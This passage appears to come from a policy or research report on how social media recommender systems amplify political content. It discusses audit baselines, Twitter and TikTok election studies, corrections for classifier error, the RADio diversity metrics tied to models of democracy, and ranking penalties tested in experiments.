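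Neither baseline is neutral. Newest-first order favors accounts that post often and at hours when people are online. Popularity reflects earlier ranking decisions, since a post that the algorithm showed to more people had more chances to collect likes. Each baseline also depends on which posts are eligible. A newest-first feed could include only posts from accounts a user follows, or every public post on the service. On TikTok, where the main feed consists largely of recommendations, these two feeds would be very different.

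Some researchers use the supply of posts as the baseline. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, the SPD published 24.1% of the videos that official party accounts uploaded to TikTok between 1 January and 23 February 2025, but its videos made up only 14.1% of the party content that simulated users aged 21 to 25 saw. The difference is ten percentage points, which the foundation calls ten per cent. The ratio of exposure to uploads is 0.59, a relative loss of about 41%. With the SPD's later vote share of 16.4% as the baseline, the ratio would be 0.86.

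Upload share is a poor baseline for a binding rule because parties control it. If a party publishes 100 of 1,000 political videos and gets 10% of the views, its ratio of view share to upload share is 1. If it then uploads another 100 videos that nobody watches, its share of uploads rises to 18% and its ratio falls to 0.55. The party now appears to be suppressed, although nobody's feed has changed.

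Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues define asymmetric amplification as an unequal distribution of political content caused by ranking systems, relative to "a neutral or alternative baseline". This leaves the choice of baseline open, which is probably right for a research agenda, but a specification has to name one. The sensible baseline depends on the decision being made. A platform that wants to know whether an update made things worse should compare it with the previous version. A regulator considering bridging-based ranking, which favours content that people who usually disagree both approve of, should compare the current feed with a bridging-based one.

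Article 38 also provides a baseline, the option without profiling that every very large platform already has. TikTok introduced its version in August 2023 (Wengeler, Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues, 2025, *Towards transparent recommender systems*). An auditor couldn't just compare people who choose this option with everyone else, because people who turn off personalisation probably have different tastes. For a fair comparison, the platform would have to assign the option at random.

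### Supply, demand and ranking

A ratio of 1.5 has several possible explanations even when everyone accepts the baseline. The party's supporters may watch its videos to the end, or its opponents may argue in the comments, and a value model that rewards watching and replies will score the videos higher in either case. The party may also be better at making videos. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's German-language study, *Digitalisiert politisiert polarisiert*, attributes part of the AfD's dominance on social media to its early start and intensive use of the platforms. Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues think outsiders can hardly prove with the data they have now that an algorithm's design caused an imbalance, because both supply and demand shape what people see.

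One way to test for amplification is to compare political parties that post equally often to audiences of similar size. If one party still gets far more views, the gap needs another explanation, such as a biased algorithm or a network of fake accounts. But audience size is partly a result of earlier recommendations, so adjusting for it also removes some of the ranking's past effect from the measurement.

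Adjusting for demand can also fail in a more basic way, by removing the effect under investigation. In the toy feed, Post A, the attack on a rival party, ranks first because it attracts replies. An auditor who compared it only with posts that had the same predicted reactions would find no amplification, since the formula treats such posts identically. The auditor should adjust for replies if critics say that the platform favours a party for its politics, but not if they say that rewarding replies promotes hostility, because the adjustment would then hide the effect they object to.

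### Two audits of Twitter

A randomised experiment avoids much of this trouble, because both groups of users have the same posts available to them and, on average, the same tastes. The best-known example is *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2022), by Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, several of whom worked at Twitter. The company had kept a random group of nearly two million daily active accounts on a newest-first feed. Huszár and colleagues compared how often tweets by elected legislators appeared in that group's feeds and in personalised feeds.

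In six of the seven countries studied, the mainstream right got more amplification than the mainstream left. In the UK, personalisation raised the Conservatives' exposure by 176% and Labour's by 112%, so the algorithm amplified the Conservatives about 1.3 times as much as Labour (2.76 ÷ 2.12). Reporting only the 176% would make the partisan difference look much larger than it was.

The Twitter study found no evidence that the platform's algorithm amplified the far left and far right more than moderate parties. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's German audit found that parties at the political extremes appeared more often in young users' feeds than centrist parties did. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies covered different platforms and years and used different baselines. Only the Twitter study could isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm.

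Even that experiment does not measure how ranking changes what people post. The users with the newest-first feed were reading posts by people who wrote for a ranked platform and had learned what it rewarded. If ranking leads politicians to write angrier posts, both groups see them, so the ratio does not reflect that effect.

Smitha Milli and colleagues measured amplification on Twitter without the company's help in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (PNAS Nexus, 2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 users, collected the top ten posts from each person's ranked feed and ten from a newest-first feed, and asked the person about both sets. The ranked feed contained more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Users said such posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer the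 political posts the algorithm had picked.

Comparing two feeds for the same person at the same moment holds that person's tastes constant. However, the newest-first feed contained only posts from accounts the user followed, while the ranked feed also drew on other accounts, so the difference between the feeds reflects both how posts were ordered and which posts were eligible. The comparison is still strong evidence that Twitter's system as a whole promoted hostile content in early 2023. It also gives an auditor a reason to think the extra exposure was unwelcome, which a party's share of views does not.

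Milli and colleagues then ordered the posts by what users said they wanted. Anger and hostility fell, but the new order may have shown people more posts from their own side. A company could report the change as an improvement or a deterioration, depending on which ratio it had to publish.

### Correcting for classifier error

On a large platform, all of these measures usually rely on classifiers, and correcting a classifier's count requires both of its error rates. Auditors can state these as sensitivity, the share of relevant views that it flags, and specificity, the share of irrelevant views that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share then mixes correct and false alarms:

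flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the correction:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 5% of views as hostile, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The corrected prevalence is (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.80 − 0.03), or about 2.6%. The raw figure is almost twice the corrected one, and more than half of the flags are false positives.

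The corrected figure depends on how accurately the error rates are estimated. With a specificity of 0.98, the same 5% would imply a prevalence of 3.8%. With 0.96 it would imply 1.3%, and with 0.95, no hostile content at all. To estimate a specificity of 0.97 to within one percentage point, an auditor would need about 1,100 views of non-hostile content checked by hand, and the prevalence could still be anywhere between 1.3% and 3.8%. Estimating it to within half a point would take about 4,500 views. For rare content, a rule with a 2% threshold would be meaningless unless it also required a check on this scale.

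Errors distort amplification ratios differently, because false alarms add a similar amount to both feeds and pull the ratio toward 1. If hostile posts really get 4% of views in the ranked feed and 2% in the baseline, the true ratio is 2, but the same classifier would flag 6.1% and 4.5%, a ratio of about 1.3. A platform with a bad classifier would therefore appear to amplify less. Correcting each share before dividing restores the ratio of 2.

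Using a classifier to compare exposure in two feeds works only if its error rates are the same in both feeds and for all the groups under comparison. A classifier that recognises official party accounts but misses fan pages would undercount any party that relies on them. The EU's many languages create the same problem, since a model that performs well in German may do badly in Maltese. The auditor then needs a separate error rate for each group, estimated from a hand-checked sample of that group's content.

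### ISD's indicators

Prevalence and amplification describe only part of what could go wrong in an election. Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues list 15 indicators for the severity of risks connected with asymmetric amplification, of which five concern scale, four scope and six remediability. This selection shows what they would measure and what the platforms' research interfaces usually omit.

| Indicator | Suggested measures | Usually missing |
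| --- | --- | --- |
| Content volume imbalance | Posts, comments and hashtags per party | Complete volumes, deleted posts |
| Reach asymmetry | Views, watch time, unique viewers | All three |
| Amplification velocity | Likes and shares per minute, time until rapid spread | Real-time data |
| Volume of boosted content | Views through recommendations ÷ views through follows | Hidden boosts by the algorithm or bots |
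| Demographic skew | Exposure per population group | Verified data on who saw what |
| Language imbalance | Harmful content and moderation delays per language | Amplification in smaller languages |
| Persistence of harmful content | Engagement after the platform has lowered a post's rank | Whether the platform lowered it |

The list is broad on purpose, and most of its entries have innocent explanations. For example, a post can accelerate because something important happened. The ratio of recommended to follow-based views, which Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues call boost intensity, lacks the baseline that an amplification ratio needs. A new party with 10 views from followers and 90 from recommendations scores 9, while an established party with 5,000 of each scores 1. The new party's score is high because hardly anyone follows it yet, so capping this ratio would protect incumbents.

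Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues avoid some of these problems because they don't rely on any single measurement and they treat asymmetric amplification as associated with risks, not as a risk in itself. Their approach is more defensible than a single ratio, but it doesn't give a ranking engineer a target.

### TikTok in two German elections

ISD tested some of these ideas on TikTok during the Brandenburg state election of September 2024 and the federal election five months later. In the lecture slides *Is TikTok a systemic risk for democracy?* (2024), Degeling summarises a Brandenburg study that seems to be ISD's. The researchers created personas with different political positions and recorded what each one saw during the campaign. They found that the AfD appeared too often and that TikTok failed to recognise some content as political. The slides give no sample size or party shares, so they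 don't show how overrepresented the AfD was.

For the federal election, Wengeler and colleagues describe how ISD's researchers trained and operated simulated accounts by hand. This let them see TikTok's "diversification labels", the categories the company says it uses to vary the feed. Most of the videos were entertainment, and political content made up less than 30%. Videos from AfD fan pages were disproportionately common among the first political videos shown to the accounts. TikTok had not labelled everything the researchers considered political.

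The labelling gap may be the most useful finding for anyone writing a specification. If TikTok limits or diversifies political videos according to its own labels, the limit doesn't apply to a fan page without the label, and any prevalence figure the company calculates from those labels also leaves that page out. The evidence about the AfD is weaker. Wengeler and colleagues give neither the number of accounts nor a baseline share in their summary, and they say the reasons for such a bias are still unknown.

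Other studies with larger or differently designed samples found an effect in the same direction. For *TikTok Regional Election Monitoring 2024*, a Potsdam team used automated accounts that imitated politically neutral young voters in Brandenburg, Saxony and Thuringia, and collected 229,807 videos between 13 August and 6 October. An early analysis used 30 invented users born in 2006 and more than 75,000 videos. Citing that analysis, the German broadcaster DW reported that AfD content "reached a much larger audience" than other parties' content. The data can show that the AfD was more prominent in feeds like those of the invented users, but not how many people its content reached. Because each invented user contributed about 2,500 videos, the sample is also closer to 30 observations than to 75,000.

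In 2025, the campaign group Global Witness tried to test recommendations without the influence of the user's own preferences. Its researchers followed eight political accounts and viewed each one's five most recent posts, to signal an interest in politics but no partisan position. The journalism site Nieman Lab reports that right-leaning posts made up 74% of the political content in the resulting feeds on TikTok, 72% on X and 59% on Instagram. Most of the lean came from accounts the researchers did not follow. This is good evidence against the idea that users get right-wing content only because they ask for it. But a recommender fills the gaps in a new user's profile with data on other users' behaviour, so their demand still influences the result, as does the supply of posts.

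Kinast and Marquart studied the supply of posts in *#bundestagswahl*, published in May 2026. They analysed nearly 48,000 posts from TikTok's research interface and found that AfD hashtags dominated throughout the federal campaign. Much of this visibility came from ordinary users, including critics of the party as well as supporters, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election*. A count of AfD hashtags would therefore include many posts opposing the party, as would any exposure measure that records which party a video is about but not whether it supports or criticises that party.

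These findings are consistent enough in direction to take seriously. However, none of the German studies compares TikTok's ranking with another ranking of the same videos for the same users, so none can give an amplification ratio as the Twitter studies could.

### Sources of data

The measured share of political content in feeds during the 2025 German campaign depends heavily on whose feeds were studied. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based organisation, ran five simulated users on TikTok and Instagram from 17 to 21 February and classified 431 of 1,000 videos as political, or 43%. The share was less than 30% for ISD's simulated accounts. In a project by the Weizenbaum Institute, the University of Zurich and two German media organisations, 681 real users donated their TikTok histories, and less than 4% of the average feed was explicitly political.

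The studies use different kinds of accounts as well as different definitions. Researchers train simulated accounts to show an interest in politics, and Democracy Reporting International cites earlier work in which up to 80% of recommended videos matched an account's assigned interests. A regulator who capped political content at 10% of views would find a violation in the results from simulated accounts but not in those from data donors.

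| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform logs | Every view in order, and the results of randomised comparisons | What users thought of the posts |
| Research interfaces | Posts, dates, hashtags, likes and shares | Views, unique viewers, the order of a feed |
| Simulated accounts | How a feed reacts to one controlled difference between users | What real users see or how it affects them |
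| Donated user data | What real volunteers saw | What other users saw, or what another ranking would have shown |

Research interfaces are best for studying supply. They usually return likes and shares but not views, so they lack the denominator for prevalence. TikTok gave academics individual records, but organisations such as ISD had to upload an analysis script to a "virtual compute environment", wait for the company to review the output, and then download aggregated results. They could not check the totals against individual videos, and ISD eventually gave up using the system for its study. Scraping, the automatic collection of what a website displays, fills some of the gaps, but it stops working when the site changes its design and can't recover figures that the platform never displays.

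Simulated accounts are the most practical way for outsiders to test how a feed responds, because they can make two accounts identical in all but one respect. But small decisions about account settings or session length can change the conclusion, as they did in research cited by *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026). The paper still recommends the method for official audits, partly because a platform's own explanation of its ranking may be wrong. In one earlier study, TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

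Donated data come closest to what users ordinarily see. In the German project, posts from official party accounts made up 1.2% of the average feed and posts from political influencers at least another 1.3%, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung, a project partner. The second figure is a minimum because the team checked only the influencers with the widest reach. The donors were mostly well-educated women in their twenties, and very few lived in eastern Germany, where the AfD is strongest, so their average is a shaky estimate for the country.

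Only the platform's logs can provide prevalence, reach and repetition for all users, and a randomised comparison against a baseline the regulator chooses. The weakness is that the company does the counting. Donated data could help even if the donors are unrepresentative, because an auditor can compare two records of the same people. If a platform's logs put political content at 4% of the donors' views and the donors' own histories show 8% under the same definition, the company needs to explain the difference.

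## Measuring diversity by standards drawn from democratic theory

Even complete exposure data can't show how much of each viewpoint people ought to see. Restricting only harmful content doesn't settle that question, because a feed still has to rank what remains. Stray, Halevy and colleagues argue in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) that it may be impossible to avoid "bad" without also defining "good", because engineers have to give the system an objective.

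Researchers who study news recommendation have proposed taking the definition of diversity from democratic theory. An organisation first states which model of democracy its feed should serve, then measures how far the feed is from what that model requires.

### Four models of democracy

The legal scholar Natali Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, worked out three such models and sketched a fourth.

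Under the liberal model, citizens decide for themselves what they need to know, and their main political task is to vote. A feed should follow their interests, even if those are cat videos and celebrity news. It may give popular views more room, and no view is entitled to an audience. However, Helberger requires that the feed reflect what users really want, and warns that manipulating them endangers democracy.

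Under the participatory model, citizens take an active part in politics and put the common good above their own preferences. A feed should show them what they ought to know and represent the main political views in proportion to the support each has. It might nudge a reader of celebrity news towards politics, and it can use emotional material to get people involved.

The deliberative model relies on people exchanging reasons with those who disagree. A feed based on it gives competing views equal room regardless of popularity, favours a calm tone, and shows each user arguments that are new to them. The critical model, which Helberger only sketches, is meant to challenge existing injustices. A feed based on it gives marginalised people more prominence than their popularity would, and provocation is welcome.

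These models would treat Post A, the attack on a rival party in the toy feed, differently. It could be acceptable under the liberal model if the user wants such posts, and under the participatory model if it draws people into politics. A deliberative feed would probably rank it lower because of its tone. Under the critical model, its ranking would depend largely on who wrote it.

### The five RADio metrics

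*Recommenders with a mission* (2020) turned the models into five metrics. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, then put all five into one mathematical form. Each metric compares the make-up of a recommended list with the make-up of a reference:

- Calibration compares the topics of the recommended articles, or how hard they are to read, with the user's reading history.
- Fragmentation compares the news events in one user's list with those in another user's list, averaged over random pairs of users.
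- Activation compares the emotional strength of the recommended articles with that of all available articles.
- Representation does the same for viewpoints, such as the political parties that articles mention.
- Alternative Voices does the same for the share of people from minority groups.

A low score means that the list resembles its reference, and a high score means that it differs. Neither is good or bad until someone picks a model:

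| Metric | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calibration (topic) | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (difficulty) | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative Voices | – | Medium | – | High |

For Representation, "reflective" means that views appear in proportion to how common they are, "equal" means that each view gets the same share, and "inverse" means that the rarest view gets the most space. The liberal model has no entry for Representation, so a feed judged by that model could show any mix of viewpoints and still pass.

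Translating a theory into ratings such as "low" or "medium" takes judgement. The participatory model's prescribed Activation is medium in the table but low in the paper's discussion of its results.

### A worked example with three viewpoints

People are more likely to see the top of a list than the bottom, so RADio gives each item a weight of 1 divided by its rank:

share of a viewpoint = sum of 1/rank for posts with that viewpoint ÷ sum of 1/rank for all posts

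Suppose a town is debating whether to close its high street to cars. Of the available posts, 60% support closure, 30% oppose it, and 10% want closure with an exemption for disabled drivers. A feed shows four posts in the order support, oppose, support, exemption. Their weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which come to 48%, 24%, 16% and 12% of the total. Support therefore gets 64% of the weighted exposure, opposition 24% and the exemption 12%.

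RADio's preferred formula then compares these shares (Q) with the reference shares (P), using the average of the two (M):

distance = √(½ × sum of P × log₂(P/M) + ½ × sum of Q × log₂(Q/M))

The sums run over the viewpoints. The expression under the root is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Its square root is a proper distance, which is the same in both directions. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they share no viewpoints.

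With the available posts as the reference, P for support is 0.60, Q is 0.64 and M is 0.62. Over all three viewpoints, the first sum is about 0.0035 and the second about 0.0036. Their average is about 0.0035, and its square root is 0.06. The mix of viewpoints in the feed is therefore very close to the mix in the available posts.

If the platform shows the same four posts in the order exemption, oppose, support, support, the weighted shares become 28% for support, 24% for opposition and 48% for the exemption.

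| Reference | Support / oppose / exemption | Distance, first order | Distance, second order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflective | 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Equal | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Inverse | 11% / 22% / 67% | 0.55 | 0.20 |

If a rule required a distance below 0.15, the first order would pass the participatory test for viewpoints and fail the other two. The second would pass only the deliberative test. The formula gives no reason to prefer one row over another, and Helberger likewise concludes that there is "no gold standard" for democratic recommenders. A rule based on the calculation can, however, require a platform to state which row it is using.

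Without the weights, both orders would score the same, because each contains 50% support, 25% opposition and 25% exemption.

A specification should also state how a feed should differ from the supply. In their tests, Vrijenhoek and colleagues always use the available articles as the reference for Representation, and they treat a high score as the target under the critical model. But a feed can score high without including the minority view at all. Four posts that all support closure would score 0.49 against the supply, higher than the 0.38 of the order that puts the exemption first. A specification based on the critical model should instead use the inverse shares as the reference and require a low distance from them.

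This problem also appears in newer work. *D-RDW* (2025), which presents a recommendation method tested on a Danish news dataset, aims for large divergence because the data don't split party mentions equally. But large divergence doesn't necessarily mean that the smaller parties gained a larger share of mentions.

### Results on real news data

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested the metrics on a Microsoft dataset that records how a million users interacted with MSN News in October and November 2019. They compared four neural recommenders, trained to predict clicks, with a random selection and a list of the most-clicked articles. These are the scores for the top ten recommendations:

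| Recommender | Calibration (topic) | Fragmentation | Activation | Representation | Alternative Voices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four neural recommenders | 0.57–0.58 | 0.88–0.90 | 0.18 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.04 |
| Most popular | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Random | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

The neural recommenders stayed closest to the topics people had read before, which is desirable under the liberal model. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest that they would also suit a public broadcaster with participatory aims, partly because their Fragmentation is low. But their score of 0.88, on a scale from 0 to 1, is low only compared with the random list's 0.94, and it means that two users' lists had little in common.

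The random list is also puzzling because it differs from the available articles most on Representation, though it should resemble them on average. Vrijenhoek and colleagues don't recommend random selection to anyone with critical aims, and they say RADio isn't meant to supply thresholds.

The viewpoint results also depend on crude labels. Activation uses the absolute value of a sentiment score, so a furious article and a delighted one can get the same number. For Alternative Voices, the software counts a named person as a minority voice if it can't find a Wikipedia page for them, so it would include a little-known councillor from the majority and leave out a famous politician from a minority. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *RADio*, call this method "largely oversimplified" and note that they had no correct labels to check it against. The test is decent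 evidence that the formula can tell recommenders apart by topic, where the labels came with the data, but weak evidence about political viewpoints.

Even with good labels, the design of a metric can change the score a lot. In the 2024 paper, replacing broad topics such as sport with finer ones such as baseball raised average Calibration from around 0.6 to around 0.8 for the same recommendations.

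### From news sites to social feeds

A news site has a limited stock of professionally written articles, mostly in one language, while a social feed mixes posts about politics with posts about friends' holidays. Many of these posts have no clear viewpoint.

Hada, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Digital "Echo Chambers"*, adapted Representation and Fragmentation to Twitter conversations about immigration and, as a less political comparison, daylight saving time. Five trained students labelled more than 25,000 English-language tweets by hand for whether they identified a problem with the topic, countered such a claim or did neither. Most tweets expressed no viewpoint. Where people took sides, the immigration conversations were less diverse than those about daylight saving time, and anti-immigration views rarely received a reply from the other side. So the metrics can be informative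 outside news sites. However, the study measured who replied to whom and did not examine what a ranking showed people.

It also shows how much work the labels take. The classifier was wrong about 30% of the immigration tweets it marked as countering an anti-immigration claim, and it missed about a quarter of the tweets that did counter one. Those results cover one topic in one language, while the EU has 24 official languages and the topics in dispute change every week.

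Language models have weakened this objection. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a re-ranking algorithm that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the political position of posts and sources on nine issues. The algorithm compares these positions with each user's own and replaces the most political fifth of the feed, partly with posts chosen by that comparison. Automatic labelling at this level of detail is therefore practical, though an auditor would still need error rates for each language.

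The user's position came from a survey. A platform that inferred every user's position would profile people by political opinion, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025) raises a similar concern about marginalised groups, whose privacy may outweigh the benefit of collecting detailed data on what they read. Reflective or equal shares of viewpoints can be measured without knowing any user's politics.

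Party systems cause a different problem, because the formula treats all categories as equally different from one another. If a country has three left-wing parties and one right-wing party, equal shares for each party give the left 75% of the exposure. Grouping parties into blocs would fix that, but someone has to decide which parties belong together, and the groupings would differ between member states.

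Two papers from 2025, *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* and *Democratizing News Recommenders*, use frames instead, the angles from which articles present an issue. Frames such as cost or security should apply across countries more easily than parties do. They don't replace viewpoints, though, because a post claiming that immigration costs too much and a post claiming that it pays for itself both use the cost frame.

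Viewpoint diversity is hard to measure when few posts are political. In the German project that collected donated TikTok histories, less than 4% of the average feed was explicitly political, or about four posts in a hundred. With four posts and three viewpoints, the lowest possible distance from equal shares is 0.13, so every such feed would exceed a limit of 0.10. Measuring over several weeks would help. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues (2024) added each user's earlier recommendations to the calculation, topic Calibration fell by an average of 0.06 for the neural recommenders. It also fell by 0.03 for the random list, because a longer list covers more of the small categories regardless of how it is ranked.

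A platform also does not need to estimate attention from rank, because its logs record what people watched. On TikTok, which shows one video at a time, weighting by 1/rank would count the first video ten times as much as the tenth, even if the user skipped the first and finished the tenth.

### Equal room for fringe views

The most common worry about diversity targets is that they would promote extreme or baseless views. Suppose 2% of posts about the high street call the plan a secret plot to confine people to their homes. If that counts as one of four viewpoints, equal representation would give it 25% of the exposure, and the inverse standard would give it more.

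Defenders can reply that none of the models requires a feed to include everything. Helberger's participatory model involves deliberately leaving some content out because attention is scarce, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues write in 2024 that a critical recommender should not promote hate speech or conspiracy theories. This answer is reasonable for a newspaper, whose editors already decide what to publish. On a social platform, somebody must draw up a list of legitimate viewpoints, and deciding what belongs on it is most of the political dispute that the metric was supposed to make manageable.

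The list is also open to manipulation. If opponents of the closure persuade the platform to count "bad for shops" and "bad for drivers" as separate viewpoints, equal representation would raise the opponents' share from one third to one half.

Reflective representation avoids giving a quarter of the feed to a tiny group, but if it mirrors the available posts, it can favour a small number of people who write most of them. RADio usually uses the available supply as its reference, and the 2024 paper warns that the metrics won't detect a supply that is already skewed. It suggests outside references, such as other organisations' content or the distribution of parties in government. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching the visibility of opinions to how common they are among users, which would raise views that many hold but few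 post about. Nobody has tested this at scale. It would require reliable data on users' political opinions, and people might dislike the result.

Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) simulated online votes in *Rules Before Oracles* to study how to choose which arguments each voter sees. They distinguish showing the widest range of reasons from showing the reasons that most people endorse, and treat the balance between the two as a choice, not a fact. When a coordinated group flooded the debate with arguments of one kind, the share of available reasons that voters saw fell from 81% to 34%. Adjusting for the number of authors limited the fall to 44%. The voters were software agents, so the figures may not apply to people, but any target that depends on what users post will need some protection against such flooding.

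### Choosing a model for a whole platform

Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of democratic model to the media organisation. That works for a newspaper, because its readers can buy a different one. A very large platform would be making that choice for a large part of a country's public debate, and a regulator that imposed a model would be deciding how citizens ought to practise politics. The DSA offers little guidance, because it lists media pluralism among the rights that platforms must consider, but pluralism is compatible with reflective, equal and inverse representation.

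The four models aren't the only options either. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that research on news recommenders has relied too much on liberal and deliberative theories and often ignored agonism, which treats conflict as a permanent and legitimate part of politics. An agonist would object to a rule that ranked Post A lower for its tone, and so might the European Board for Digital Services, which counts tolerance of controversial speech as part of civic discourse.

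A platform that refuses to choose a democratic model still ends up favouring one. The 2024 paper observes that most current recommenders follow the liberal model "inadvertently", because they predict what each user will click on. They may not meet Helberger's condition for a liberal feed, since the Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' study did not prefer the political posts picked for them. *A Right to Constructive Optimization* argues that people have a legitimate claim, as citizens and not only as consumers, that very large platforms respect their interests when they optimise.

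A more modest rule based on the framework would require disclosure without setting a target. A platform could report its distance from reflective, equal and inverse shares for a few major issues, along with the labels and error rates behind them. *RADio-* (2025) already provides simplified code that lets users configure what to compare, so the calculation would take little work. Critics could then show that a ranking change moved the feed away from equal representation, the platform could answer that it had aimed for proportionality, and the public would at least know which kind of diversity the platform had chosen.

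## Writing a measure into the ranking

A platform that can measure hostility or diversity still has to use the measurement to reorder posts. It can adjust each post's score, set limits for the feed as a whole, or rank by other evidence of what people want. The choice of method can change which posts are removed, even when the hostility scores are the same.

### Penalties and bonuses

The simplest method subtracts a penalty:

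new score = engagement score − k × hostility

A classifier supplies the hostility score, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the platform chooses k, the strength of the penalty. Suppose that in the toy feed the classifier gives 0.8 to Post A (the attack on a rival party), 0.1 to Post B (the explainer on a council vote), and 0 to Post C (the holiday photo).

| Post | Engagement score | Hostility | Score at k = 0.4 | Same, if the classifier wrongly gives B 0.5 |
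| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: attack on a rival party | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| B: explainer on a council vote | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| C: holiday photo | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

At k = 0.4, the attack falls from first place to last. The explainer comes first only if k is between about 0.29 and 0.5. Above 0.5 the photo takes first place, because the penalty for the explainer's slight hostility then exceeds its lead. The DSA doesn't set k, so a company could choose 0.2 and truthfully report that it penalises hostile posts, although the order of this feed would stay the same.

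The last column shows what happens if the classifier wrongly gives the explainer 0.5 instead of 0.1, perhaps because the explainer quotes an angry exchange in the council chamber. The explainer then drops below the attack. A much smaller error, giving it 0.13, would be enough to put the photo ahead of the explainer. Posts that report on political conflict are likely to contain hostile words, so a classifier with a low average error rate could still do badly on the posts that matter most here.

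Since a fixed penalty weakens when the platform raises the weight on replies, multiplying makes the rule sturdier:

new score = engagement score × (1 − m × hostility)

The explainer ranks above the attack only if m exceeds 0.45 at a reply weight of 10, or 0.61 at a weight of 20, so a platform that had set m at 0.7 could double the weight from 10 to 20 without changing m. But when a score is negative, the multiplication raises it by bringing it closer to zero. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes how X's ranking code avoids negative totals by mapping them to a narrow range just above zero.

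Platforms already subtract points for predicted complaints. Twitter's 2023 formula gave a predicted report a weight of about −369, according to the newsletter post *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*. A 1% chance that a user would report a post therefore lowered its score by 3.69 points, more than seven certain likes would add. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan welcomed the high weight on negative feedback because it let people improve their feeds by rejecting posts. But complaints measure what people object to, and a party's supporters might well report an accurate attack on it.

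A bonus works the same way, except that it is added to the score, and it can have unintended effects. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, in which 28 celebrities recorded clips telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, the platform added a bonus to the clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m., until the user had received one of the clips. The platform never told the researchers how large the bonus was.

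During the campaign week in 2022, 18.5% of the treatment group received a clip, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues think that reactions to the clips showed users liked celebrity videos more than the recommender had predicted, so it began to supply more of them.

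The random assignment and the sample of 200,000 users make this strong evidence that the bonus backfired. The explanation is less certain, since it rests on later patterns in the recommendations. If the explanation is right, a bonus for council explainers could lead the recommender to predict that some users enjoy politics, and it might then show them more attacks on rival parties. A platform would have to keep measuring after the bonus ended to find out whether this happens.

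### From a social-science scale to a score

The penalty is only as good as the score it uses. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam et al., 2023) builds such a score from a scale that political scientists use to measure anti-democratic attitudes in people. The paper calls the result a societal objective function, meaning a social-science measure that a ranking system can optimise.

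The scale has eight parts: dislike of the other party's supporters, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between parties, distrust of people in general, reluctance to mix with the other side, and biased judgement of politicised facts. Jia and colleagues adapted it to posts by rating how strongly a post would promote each attitude, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (strongly), for a total between 8 and 24. Two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts by hand, and their ratings agreed closely.

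In March 2023, 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans took part in an experiment. Most of them read 60 of these posts in one of six arrangements, and one group saw no feed. Everyone then rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows the difference in animosity compared with people who saw the posts with the most likes, shares and comments first.

| Feed | Difference in animosity (points) |
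| --- | --- |
| Anti-democratic posts at the bottom | −5.0 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.5 |
| Anti-democratic posts behind a warning | −3.2 (not statistically significant) |
| Newest first | −4.8 |
| Balanced between left and right | −1.0 (not statistically significant) |
| No feed | −8.1 |

The re-ranked feed reduced animosity by about a quarter of a standard deviation, with no detected loss of satisfaction or reading time. But newest-first order did just as well without any scoring. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices. The experiment is decent evidence that sorting political posts by popularity increases animosity for a few minutes, but it gives little reason to prefer the eight-part score to newest-first order. The feeds were also entirely political, whereas Jia and colleagues cite estimates that political posts make up 2% of what people see on Facebook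 and 6% on Twitter.

The researchers then turned the rating instructions into prompts for GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. On 200 posts they had set aside, the correlation between its total scores and their own was 0.75. In a second experiment, with 558 people, average animosity was 69.3 with the feed ordered by GPT-4's scores and 74.8 with the feed ordered by popularity, a result close to the first experiment's.

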